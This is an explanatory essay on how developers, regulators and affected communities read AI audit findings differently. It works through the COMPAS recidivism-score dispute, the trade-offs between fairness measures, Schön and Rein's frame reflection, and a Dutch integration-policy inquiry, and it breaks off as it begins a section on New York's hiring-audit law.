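# Frame reflection and AI harm evidence: whether developers, regulators and affected communities see the same problem in the same findings

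## What does an AI audit finding establish, and what does it leave open?

Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, police forces use them to search crowds for faces, and welfare offices use them to pick out claims for closer review. Some of these systems make mistakes that lead to people losing a job or an income, or spending a night in a cell. Journalists, researchers, regulators and the companies that use these systems have published a good deal of evidence about such harm. Yet people who accept the same figures about the same system still disagree about whether it is sound, unfair, or something nobody should have built. Donald Schön and Martin Rein, who wrote about stubborn policy disputes in general, attributed such disagreement to frames, the often unstated structures of belief and value through which people select what matters in a situation. But some disputes about AI harm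 turn out to be misunderstandings of a statistic, so it helps to know first what the evidence establishes on its own.

The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it on people. A police force that writes its own software is both. A regulator is a public body with legal power to supervise or penalize that use. The affected community includes the people the system is used on, others affected by its errors, and the groups that speak for them.

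### Audits, incident reports and disclosures

An audit finding is a result from a structured test or review of an AI system, such as a gap in error rates between men and women. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts an assessment as an audit only if it is done by someone operationally separate from the engineers, compares a particular system with stated expectations, and aims at accountability. The paper classes auditors as internal or external according to whether they have a contractual relationship with the organisation they examine. The organisation often selects and pays its internal auditors, who typically test for compliance and try to limit its liability. External auditors, including academics, journalists and advocacy groups, choose their own targets, but they struggle to get data and are exposed to retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish. Before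 measuring anything, both kinds of auditor have to decide which harm to look for and what standard to hold the system to, and much of the later argument is about those two decisions.

An incident report records an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match. The injured person, a lawyer, a reporter or the deployer's staff may write it. It is good evidence that such an event can happen, and sometimes of how it happened. It doesn't show how often such events happen relative to how much the system is used. Ten reports about one system and two about another may mean that the first is worse, that more people use it, or that the people it harmed had better legal help.

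The remaining kind of evidence is the harm disclosure, a statement that a developer or deployer publishes about the harms or risks of its own system. Its writers have the closest view of the system and the largest stake in how it looks. Outsiders can partly check what a disclosure contains, but they have very little chance of checking what it leaves out.

*Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four British regulators, describes a series of information gaps. Developers are likely to know more about a system's performance than the organisations that buy it. Those organisations usually know more than the people they use it on and the regulators who must check that the use is lawful.

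The parties differ in their power to act on an audit finding. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model. A deployer can move the cut-off score, add a human check or switch the model off, usually without understanding it in any depth. Regulators can compel disclosure. Britain's competition authority, for example, can demand data and code from a business and require individuals to attend interviews. Regulators are also interested in more than the model, since the law generally concerns the whole decision, including human review. The affected person often sees only the decision, and can complain, sue or talk to a journalist. People consulted by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum said that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no means of redress. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also reviewed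 audits by journalists, law firms, consultancies and public bodies. They concluded that only some of these audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Readers turn a finding into a diagnosis when they answer four questions: what is wrong, what caused it, who is responsible, and what would fix it. In 2016, a newsroom and a software company used the same dataset on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, and answered all four questions differently.

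Northpointe, since renamed equivant, developed COMPAS. The tool used 137 questions, some answered by defendants and others filled in by staff from criminal records, to produce a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, the sheriff's office gave the scores to judges, who weighed them when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Defendants could not find out what drove their scores. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company gave reporters the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

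ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that Eric Holder, as US Attorney General, had asked the federal sentencing commission to study possible bias in risk assessments, but the commission was not doing so. It also cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk instruments, which found that one or two studies had examined whether most of them worked, and that the people who developed the instruments had frequently done those studies.

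ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, acted as an external auditor. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the newsroom used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to later court records by name and date of birth. In a sample they checked, the matching had an error rate of a little under 4%. They had two full years of follow-up for 7,214 people. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a medium or high score as a flag.

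The argument relied on three measures, each calculated over a different group of people. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low. Predictive value is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend. ProPublica published the counts behind all three.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
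|---|---|---|
| People with scores and two years of follow-up | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Medium or high score (flag) | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that made the case to the public, led with the false positives and false negatives. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as a risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. The subtitle described the software as biased against Black people. The article also told individual stories and paired photographs of Bernard Parker,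 rated high risk, and Dylan Fugett, rated low risk. Such stories, like incident reports, make the harm vivid, but the error rates are needed to show that it goes beyond a few bad cases.

The Black defendants in the data had longer criminal records, but this explains only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among people who had not reoffended, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72, still well above 1.

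Northpointe's statisticians reanalysed the same dataset and responded in July 2016, relying on the bottom row of the table. Among defendants flagged as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge could interpret the flag in about the same way for both groups. The company called the racial gap in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different score distributions, and said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

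A judge at a bail hearing knows the defendant's risk score but not what the defendant will go on to do, whereas a false positive rate can be calculated only for people whose later conduct is already known. *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton, 2019), which studies the two sides' texts as well as their statistics, likewise distinguishes error rates, which look back from outcomes, from predictive values, which look forward from scores. Hamilton also points out that the forward-looking measures suited Northpointe. They showed racial gaps of 4 and 6 percentage points, against 21 and 20 for the measures ProPublica preferred, and Northpointe described its own choice as the "correct" one, as though statistics could prove that. Her criticism of the company's motive seems fair, but it doesn't make predictive value the wrong measure for a judge to want.

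In its rejoinder, ProPublica accepted that a group with more new arrests would be expected to get more flags, but argued that COMPAS worked reasonably well for judges, its main customers, and less well for defendants. COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk categories when 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did, so its errors tended to overstate risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the newsroom that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

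Even people who have spent months with the data can confuse these denominators. At one point the rejoinder gives 45% as the share of *higher-risk* Black defendants whom the tool had misclassified, but 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged as higher risk. Among flagged defendants, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so by that measure the error rate was higher for white defendants.

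### Why the measures could not agree

The two sides agreed on the arithmetic, and a small example shows how both could be right about it. Suppose a tool performs equally well in two groups of 100 people, in that 60% of those it flags in each group reoffend and it flags 60% of those who reoffend.

In group A, 50 people reoffend, and the tool flags 30 of them. Those 30 must make up 60% of the people it flags, so it flags 50 people in total, 20 of them wrongly. Since 50 people in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

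In group B, 30 people reoffend and 70 do not. The tool flags 30 people, 18 who reoffend and 12 who do not, so it wrongly flags about 17% of the 70 who do not reoffend. A person in group A who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

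Chouldechova put the relation into one equation. Write *p* for the base rate (the share of a group that reoffends), PPV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation follows from counting flags. Correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags, also as a share of the group, by the share of people who did not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match, provided the tool makes some wrong flags and some right ones. The base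 rates in Broward County were 51% and 39%, so some imbalance was bound to appear, and moving the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics of ProPublica had suggested, did not remove it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for probability scores without a cut-off. They considered three requirements. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people in either group with a score of 70% reoffend. The average score among people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score among people who do not. A method can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The proof does not depend on software, so a human judge who estimated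 risks by instinct would face the same limit.

The results still leave designers some options. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibrated scores can coexist with equality across groups on a single error measure, such as the false negative rate. A designer can also give up equal predictive value and set different cut-offs for different groups, which Chouldechova thought might be preferable in some cases.

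In the small example, lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping flags 60% reliable would mean flagging only about 13 of the 50 reoffenders, down from 30. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova similarly found that matching the white false positive rate at equal predictive value would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. The rates could instead be equalised by flagging another 16 people in group B for no reason. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 40%, and only 39% of flags in group B would be right. Nobody would propose this, which suggests that people who ask for equal error rates want something more than equality.

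Northpointe's defence went too far in calling the gap in false positive rates a "natural consequence". The equation rules out a gap of zero, but it allows one smaller than the observed 21 points. If COMPAS had kept each group's predictive value but missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups (37%, its overall rate), applying the equation to ProPublica's counts would give false positive rates of about 39% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Roughly half of the observed gap therefore came from base rates and predictive values, and the other half from the tool's tendency to miss white reoffenders more often. Whether Northpointe could have built a tool with those rates is an empirical question.

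### Which error matters, and whether to score people at all

The fairness theorems establish that several desirable measures cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Someone still has to choose which measures to equalize, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The choice depends a good deal on what the deployer does with a flag. If a flag brings a harsher penalty, false positives harm people who would never have reoffended. She showed that under a simple two-level sentencing rule, the average extra penalty for such people in the worse-off group is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false positive may then benefit the person flagged, while people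 the tool misses lose out, so the same error rates would give different people grounds for complaint. Estimates she cites treat a missed reoffender as 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Such estimates depend on a judgement about how a victim's loss compares with a defendant's. Employers face a version of the choice too, although auditors of hiring tools often report an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate), which doesn't measure whether individual decisions were right.

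ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by counting arrests, because arrests are what the records contain. Chouldechova noted that police in the United States had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest federal figures, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police also catch members of one group more readily than members of another, the base rates partly reflect policing. The theorems still hold for whatever outcome is used, but the Broward County data cannot establish that the groups' true reoffending rates differ by 12 points.

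*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reported that a mistake over screening dates had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year dataset, and that correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds, but it does reduce the predictive value of COMPAS. If the error rates stay the same, the share of flagged people who reoffended falls from 61% to about 52%. This is awkward for Northpointe, which based its case on predictive value, although its argument was about whether that value was equal between the groups, not how high it was.

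The Leadership Conference Education Fund's press release *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* announced a 2018 joint statement urging American jurisdictions to keep risk scores out of pretrial decisions altogether. The signatories wanted fewer arrests, an end to money bail and strict limits on detention before trial. Monique Dixon of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund argued that data produced by biased policing make Black and Brown people look riskier than white people. David Robinson of Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, asked "risk of what?" He objected that tools trained on missed court dates and failed drug tests encourage judges to think the scores show a person's chance of hurting someone or fleeing.

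The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund reported that New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients as a moderate to high risk of flight and had not recommended their release, yet 95% of the fund's clients made every court date. The fund had paid these clients' bail and they were not a random sample, so the figures don't establish the tool's error rate. They do show that a group can have a high rate of court attendance even when most of its members were rated as flight risks.

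On this view, the problem is that people are jailed before they have had a trial. Money bail and policing cause it, the jurisdictions are responsible, and the remedy is a proper individual hearing. Parties share a problem if they would all accept the same change as solving it, and no adjustment to COMPAS would have satisfied them all. Equal false positive rates would have met ProPublica's main complaint. But Northpointe would have objected that a flag no longer meant the same thing for every defendant, and the coalition would still have seen people in jail based on a score.

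However, the people who speak for defendants disagreed with one another. The *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) records that five organisations, including public defenders' associations, had endorsed validated risk tools in May 2017. The 2019 document warned that the tools fail to address existing racial bias in the justice system and asked that such concerns guide how courts introduce and monitor them, but it did not ask for their removal. Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, report that many civil rights advocates believe the tools should play no role, but that courts should restrict them where they remain. The coalition's own statement included a similar fallback. Some of the opposition to scoring was therefore a judgement about what courts would do with the scores, which evidence could in principle have changed.

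State agencies have continued to use risk scores. The Nebraska Department of Correctional Services' *Risk Assessment Study* (2025) describes validated tools as widely used by state agencies in sentencing, supervision and parole. Castillo (2026) reports new research in which similarly accurate models rate inmates' risk differently, along with a proposal to prefer the lower rating in case of doubt. Michigan scheduled a pilot of a new prisoner classification system for 1 December 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated the figure.

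## How do Schön and Rein explain disputes that evidence does not settle?

A correction to ProPublica's COMPAS data, which anyone with the court records could check, settled how many people in the dataset should have counted as reoffenders, but no similar check could settle whether courts should score people awaiting trial. Rein and Schön (1991), in *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, discuss disputes of this second kind, such as those over nuclear arms, welfare and the status of women. Evidence does little to resolve these disputes, and they tend to last. An election, a power grab or a bargain may settle one for a while, or the dispute may fade as circumstances change and return later in a new form.

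Schön and Rein both taught at MIT. Rein was a professor of social policy, and Schön had worked as an industrial consultant and a government administrator. They thought officials were as capable as academics of examining the assumptions behind a dispute, and that it was important for them to do so. Braun writes in *Between representation and narration* that they saw intractable conflicts over abortion, health care and welfare reform as a threat to liberal democracy, because such conflicts strain its institutions and end in stalemate or push people towards more radical positions.

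Rein and Schön argued that people construct a policy problem through frames that combine facts, values, theories and interests, so that the parties to a dispute even "disagree about the nature of their disagreements". They rejected the more obvious explanation that the parties agree about the facts and differ in their values. Schön had been blunter in a 1987 talk at Strathclyde University. *Using Disagreements for Superordinate Frame Configuration* (1993), an essay on the website Laetus in Praesens, reports that he called emotion, values and politics "junk categories", which people use to explain a dispute they understand poorly without having to question their own approach. For example, a statistician who attributes a critic's objection to politics has no reason to ask whether the study measured the right thing.

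### From an unclear situation to a problem

A policy dispute begins in a situation that contains far more than anyone can attend to. Schön and Rein described frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation". Braun explains that people use frames to pick out a few features of the situation, relate them to one another and decide what needs fixing. McDowell, Canepa and Ferreira break this process into steps in *Frames, Perceptions, and Interpretations*, the notes of an MIT class on Schön's ideas. People first name some of what they see, then organise what they have named, and only then can they describe a problem.

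The name people give a problem strongly influences what they recommend doing about it. In Schön's example, a planner who calls a slum a blight is already thinking about how to remove it, while one who calls it a community is thinking about how to build on what is there. Schön called this step from facts to recommendations the "normative leap". He thought people made it largely through metaphor. Once a planner has compared a neighbourhood to a disease, clearing it seems to follow.

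McDowell tried this with the class using a short account of Framingham, Massachusetts, where shopping malls had drawn trade away from the town centre and a General Motors plant had closed. Brazilian immigrants then opened shops and restaurants downtown, property values began to rise, and landowners and the city started planning to redevelop the area. The Brazilian merchants were organising in response. Each participant wrote one sentence stating the underlying problem, and the class sorted the sentences into three groups. The first was mostly about the immigrants' lack of leadership and decision-making power. The second was about a struggle over whose town it was, and included the charge that the city and its business allies were imposing a plan that harmed the Brazilian community. The third was about a failure of dialogue and the lack of a common vision. The three views call for different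 remedies, since training community leaders would do little for someone who thinks the redevelopment plan itself is causing the harm.

This was only a classroom exercise, and none of the participants stood to lose a shop. One participant thought the groups' ideas were very similar underneath, perhaps because their members had similar backgrounds. Even so, everyone had heard the same brief account at the same time, and it did not settle what the problem was.

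"Urban renewal" and "gentrification", as Braun points out, may refer to the same events, while the people who use them see different problems, blame different culprits and recommend different action. Suppose that rents in a district rise by a third in five years. Someone who calls this renewal sees the rise as a sign of success, because people want to live there again, while someone who calls it gentrification sees the rise itself as the harm. A more accurate rent survey would change neither view. A study of what happened to the previous tenants might help settle the dispute, but only if the supporters of renewal thought that the tenants' fate mattered in judging whether it had worked.

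### Why more evidence may not help

People are seldom aware of using a frame and think they are simply describing what is there. Few could state their frame if asked, so Schön and Rein advised analysts to study the stories people tell about a policy. They also thought people discover their own frames when something resists them. An engineer who has always judged a scoring tool by its error rates may notice the habit only when a defence lawyer refuses to discuss error rates.

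A frame also affects what someone will accept as a relevant fact. ProPublica and Northpointe treated an arrest in the COMPAS data as a fact about the defendant, while the civil rights groups that opposed risk scores treated it as partly a fact about the police. A larger database would not help anyone choose between the two readings.

Schön and Rein argued that people also work out their interests from the way they have framed the situation. Defendants may have an interest in a more accurate score if they see the score as a way out of jail, or in having no score if they see it as a reason for being kept there. Braun notes that the usual theories of bargaining instead take each party's interests as given, so a mediator only has to find a deal that serves them.

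This part of the theory is hard to test. A company that has sold a product has an obvious interest in defending it, which can explain its conduct without reference to frames. If defenders of the theory always reply that the company's frame shapes how it sees its interests, then no conduct could count against the theory. The reasoning can also be circular if an observer infers a frame from someone's stubbornness and then uses the frame to explain the stubbornness. Better evidence comes from cases in which people with similar interests diagnose a finding differently. For example, organisations that speak for American defendants split over risk scores, although they differed partly in how they expected courts to behave.

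Schön and Rein wrote that controversies were "relatively immune" to evidence, which leaves room for evidence to change a frame. Schön's remark in 1987 that a frame can deal with any evidence applied to people who were sufficiently attached to it. Their proposed remedy includes checking one's frame against new evidence, which would be pointless if evidence never made a difference. The lecturer in the MIT class went further than they did, agreeing with someone who concluded that more data would never change a frame and saying that people fit new information into the frame they already have.

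Schön held that people can settle disagreements reasonably when they share a frame, and that disputes between frames are harder. In *Building Bridges Across Frames?*, Scholten and van Nispen draw on earlier writers on policy analysis to divide problems into three types. When a problem is well structured, people accept a single framing and leave the matter to technicians. When it is moderately structured, they are unsure about either the goals or the means, and they bargain. When it is ill structured, they disagree about what the problem is, and the result is often what Scholten and van Nispen call "dialogues of the deaf".

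The dispute over COMPAS contains all three kinds of problem. Counting the reoffenders correctly is a job for technicians. People who accept risk scores can bargain over where to set the cut-off. Whether to score defendants at all is an ill-structured problem, and someone who treats it as a matter of counting or bargaining will probably annoy the other side without persuading them. People can also make the reverse mistake and call a dispute a clash of frames to avoid checking a number.

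### What people say and what institutions do

In his earlier work on professionals, Schön distinguished the theory people offer when asked about their work from the one they follow in practice. He and Rein made a similar distinction for policies between rhetorical frames, which people use to persuade others, and action frames, which are evident in what institutions do. McDowell and colleagues compare rhetorical frames to weapons because a side wins by exposing the weaknesses of its opponents' frames while hiding those of its own.

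What people say about a policy and what they do can come to differ widely without anyone lying. Braun describes research by Lenschow and Zito (1998) on the European Union's waste and farming policies. Officials increasingly talked about sustainability, but their actions had largely not changed because established institutions such as the Common Agricultural Policy were still based on older assumptions.

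An AI company's harm disclosure is good evidence of its rhetorical frame but poor evidence of its action frame. Identifying the action frame would require knowing which errors the staff track, where they set the cut-off, and what would make them switch the system off. A regulator that promises to protect the public also has an action frame, which shows in the cases it chooses to pursue.

### What frame reflection asks of the parties

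Schön and Rein thought of a policy as something people design. They compared the process to a conversation in which officials introduce a version of the policy, the people affected respond in ways nobody planned for, and the officials revise the policy or their idea of its purpose. This helps explain why Schön and Rein were more hopeful than their description of controversies might suggest. Two people can argue about welfare in the abstract indefinitely without changing their frames, but if they have to run a benefits office together, they must agree on how to handle the next claim, and in doing so they may discover what each had been assuming.

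Frame reflection is the deliberate form of this process. According to Scholten and van Nispen, it requires the parties to make their frames explicit, to be willing to examine critically whether their own frames are internally consistent and fit new evidence, and to put themselves in the other parties' position. Schön hoped that a new frame could emerge from the conflicting ones. He distrusted negotiated agreements that left the frames unchanged, because carrying them out usually creates new disagreements.

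He also admitted that planners would need very strong psychological skills. McDowell and colleagues describe a willingness to reframe as "an act of vulnerability". Anyone who admits during a public dispute that their frame leaves something out gives their opponents an argument, which a rhetorical frame is meant to prevent. That would be risky for a company facing lawsuits.

In *Frame Reflection* (1994), the book that sets out their theory in full, Schön and Rein argue that people who design and run programmes can settle disputes that look insoluble in abstract debate. Their main evidence is three cases: early retirement in Germany, homelessness in Massachusetts, and Project Athena, which brought networked computers into teaching at MIT.

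Three cases can show that such settlements happen, but not how often. It is also hard to be sure reflection produced them, since Rein and Schön list elections, power grabs and bargains among the things that quieten a controversy. Project Athena seems the weakest support for a claim about public policy, because it took place inside Rein and Schön's own university, where staff shared an employer and had strong reasons to keep working together. German early retirement is a better test because employers, unions and the state have separate interests, but all three are organised and used to dealing with one another. Homelessness in Massachusetts is the closest to the disputes about AI harm, because homeless people depend on services that others design and have little power to withhold their cooperation.

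Schön and Rein assume that the parties to a dispute are involved in the same situation, have some reason to act together, and have enough willingness to look at their own assumptions. People who speak of renewal and people who speak of gentrification, for example, are talking about the same streets. The parties need not agree on which facts are relevant or on what the problem is, since the problem is what they are disputing. The three conditions usually hold in a benefits office or a university, so they are easy to overlook. They may not hold between a software company and the people its customers score, and critics have asked what reflection can achieve where one side has most of the power.

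### Framing as an activity

Van Hulst and Yanow (2016), in *From Policy "Frames" to "Framing"*, start from Schön and Rein's work but prefer to speak of framing, as something people do, rather than of a frame as a fixed object in someone's head. People make sense of events as they happen by selecting, naming and categorising things and telling stories about them. They also frame their own identities and the policy process itself, for example by treating a meeting as a consultation or as a negotiation. Rein had moved in a similar direction by 2003, when, Braun reports, he and David Laws were describing frames as systems of belief bound up with identity and thought that both could change together during a dispute.

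The amendment makes frame reflection look harder. If framing is tied to identity, asking people to reconsider how they see a problem may amount to asking them to reconsider who they are. A data scientist who has spent ten years making models fairer is unlikely to hear "this model should not exist" as a suggestion about how to define the problem. Laws and Rein also concluded from the American environmental justice movement that challenging the dominant beliefs is not enough, and that a new frame has to become part of people's habits and of how institutions work.

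Van Hulst, Metze and colleagues (2024), in *Discourse, framing and narrative*, even call Schön and Rein's frame analysis "somewhat outdated", though they cite van Hulst and Yanow's own article as their authority. The newer approach has drawbacks, which Braun sets out fairly. Sorting a fixed set of texts into fixed categories gives results that others can check, but it may miss how positions change. Researchers can catch those changes by following a dispute as it unfolds, though they are then more likely to tidy up loose ends to make the story coherent. Written evidence about AI systems consists mostly of audits, statements and legal filings, each from a particular date, so it is better suited to the older method. Any frame inferred from it is best treated as what a party maintained at the time.

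Frames can also change without anyone reflecting on them. In *Primary and secondary reframing*, Rein (2000) uses the term "primary reframing" for the open debate that he and Schön had studied in 1994. In secondary reframing, people working in one policy field hand some of their work to another field, which deals with it according to its own goals and logic. This can happen without anyone winning an argument, because the people involved are only trying to make a policy work. Rein's examples are mental health in the United States and unemployment in Europe. In France, public debate from the start of the twentieth century had produced a new understanding of unemployment. Later, as unemployment rose, government and employers moved people out of work into disability and retirement schemes. The government then tried to stop the transfers, and firms adapted in turn.

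Rein looked for the same pattern in American child welfare but found no clear evidence that failures there had led to children being passed on to the criminal justice system. Still, the French example suggests that in Schön and Rein's earlier case of early retirement, what looks like a settled dispute about pensions may be an unsettled one about jobs. Something similar could happen when a county that wants fewer people in jail adopts a risk score. The statisticians who maintain the score are responsible for its predictions but not for the size of the jail population.

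### A Dutch evaluation that became part of the dispute

Scholten and van Nispen offer a closer test of the theory, in a case where politicians asked for evidence to settle a controversy and then argued over the evidence. In the early 2000s, after the attacks of 11 September and the murder of the populist politician Pim Fortuyn, many Dutch parties declared that the country's policy for integrating immigrants had failed. Parliament passed a motion that called the policy insufficiently successful and set up a committee to find out why. The committee, named after its chair, S. A. Blok, had members from across the political spectrum.

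A working group first rewrote the question so that the committee could also find that the policy had succeeded. The committee then commissioned the Verwey-Jonker Institute to review existing research and gave it two and a half months. Several other experts had already declined because they had been too close to the policy or thought the time was too short. The institute concluded that the policy had been relatively successful, above all in education, but less so in work, income and cultural matters.

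The committee held interviews and public hearings, largely to test these findings. It also wrote its own definition of integration, which stressed legal equality, participation in work and education, the Dutch language and respect for common norms. It found that, by this definition, the integration of many immigrants had been "a total or partial success", and it credited the immigrants and the host society more than the government.

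The inquiry met with hostility, much of it early. The Socialist Party had first proposed the inquiry, but its member left the committee and complained that experts with a multicultural bias had too much influence. Before the final report came out, representatives of two governing parties decided to keep calling the policy a failure whatever the report concluded. Critics said that the committee had ignored religion, crime and culture. They paid surprisingly little attention to the institute's own doubts about cultural integration, which would have helped their case. The cabinet replied that if many immigrants had wholly or partly integrated, others had not, and that the second conclusion was decisive. Parliament adopted many of the committee's practical recommendations, but leading politicians continued to reject its main finding.

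Scholten and van Nispen trace the trouble to changes in the policy's goals. At first, Dutch officials expected immigrants to go home and encouraged them to keep their own culture so that they could. Later, officials supported minority cultures as part of a multicultural society. After that they emphasised work and civic duties, and by the time of the inquiry the government wanted cultural adaptation. An immigrant community that had kept its language and customs would have counted as a success under the early policies and a failure under the latest. The institute had warned that judging old policies by new goals would be anachronistic.

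Scholten and van Nispen use the policy theorist Frank Fischer's four levels of policy evaluation to show what the committee missed. The same levels can also apply to a pretrial risk score such as COMPAS.

| Fischer's level | Question about Dutch integration policy | Equivalent question about a pretrial risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical verification | Did the measures do what the government promised, such as reduce unemployment among immigrants? | Do people with higher scores have more new arrests? |
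| Situational validation | Did the policy improve the situation, given its own definition of integration? | Do judges who see the scores make better decisions about release? |
| System vindication | What did the policy mean for institutions such as the welfare state? | What does scoring do to the courts, and to the presumption of innocence? |
| Social choice | What kind of society did the policy assume, and how did it value equality, liberty and diversity? | When may the state lock someone up for what they might do? |

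The Blok Committee worked mainly on the first two levels, while politicians and the public were arguing about the other two. Scholten and van Nispen conclude that it should have examined and compared the competing frames instead of adding its own. Most AI audits stay on the first level, and some reach the second. That is a reasonable limit, but it leaves objections about the courts or the presumption of innocence unanswered.

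The case supports Schön and Rein's explanation of such disputes better than it supports frame reflection as a remedy. People with different frames drew opposite conclusions from the same report, much as Schön and Rein would have predicted. It is less clear whether a different design would have led to frame reflection, because politicians who announce their verdict in advance don't meet the condition of willingness. The inquiry also had faults that critics on any side could have objected to and that a better study would have avoided. The institute had no measurements from before the policy began and no comparison group, so it couldn't establish what the policy had caused. One committee member had previously been the junior minister for education, so she was helping to evaluate her own record.

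### Comparing diagnoses

Comparing how different groups read an audit finding requires using the same questions for all of them. Van Hulst and colleagues describe framing as linking a cue, meaning a piece of information or an event, to a frame that gives it meaning. An audit finding is one such cue. Another is news of more oil drilling in the Arctic, which can be framed as an environmental problem, an opportunity for the region or an answer to the world's demand for energy.

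They also quote the most widely used definition of framing, published in 1993 by Robert Entman, who studied political communication. For Entman, people frame a subject when they make parts of it prominent to put forward a "problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation". The four questions that make up a diagnosis come from this list, in the same order: what is wrong, what caused it, who is responsible, and what would put things right. The third question is narrower than Entman's moral evaluation, which could also be a judgement that a practice is cruel or unjust without anyone in particular being to blame.

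The "and/or" is useful because many statements answer only some of the questions. For example, a company may describe an error and its technical cause in detail without mentioning responsibility, while a campaign group may say clearly who is to blame but be vague about the cause.

Entman's definition comes from a different tradition. Braun places it among studies of how media professionals deliberately present an issue, whereas Schön and Rein were mainly concerned with assumptions people do not know they are making. Applying the four questions to published statements brings out rhetorical frames first. The answers need to be checked against conduct: what a developer changed after the finding, what a regulator enforced, and what the affected people kept demanding after they were offered something.

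Neither Entman nor Schön and Rein provide a test for whether two different diagnoses are about one problem. The test of a shared problem is whether all the parties would accept the same change as solving it, even if they disagree about the cause or who is to blame. Two engineers and a patient may blame different people for a faulty heart monitor, but all three will be satisfied when it stops giving false alarms. Agreement in words is a less reliable sign of a shared problem, since everyone in the COMPAS dispute opposed bias but they did not agree on a remedy.

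Parties to a dispute can accept a compromise without regarding the problem as solved. The civil rights coalition that opposed pretrial risk scores had a fallback position on how courts should restrict the tools, but it would not have regarded those restrictions as a solution. Dutch politicians could adopt the Blok Committee's recommendations as useful steps and still deny that integration had partly succeeded. Often no one has offered the parties the change in question, so an analyst must infer whether they would regard it as a solution. That inference is safest where they have said in advance what would satisfy them, or where they have received part of what they asked for and kept objecting.

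There are two possible explanations when parties see different problems in the same findings. They may have framed one situation in conflicting ways, as the Dutch politicians and the Blok Committee did. Each side then thinks the other has misunderstood what is at stake. Or they may be concerned with separate matters that involve the same system, and each could get what it wants without the other changing its mind. Frame reflection is a response to conflicting frames, and it has much less to offer people whose concerns are separate.

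## What do New York's hiring audits show employers, enforcers and job applicants?

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers must publish the results, so software companies, officials and job applicants can all read the same figures, but they have drawn very different conclusions from them. Some of these differences look like conflicts between frames, but others have ordinary causes, such as applicants leaving a question blank and an agency checking too little.

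### What the law asks of employers

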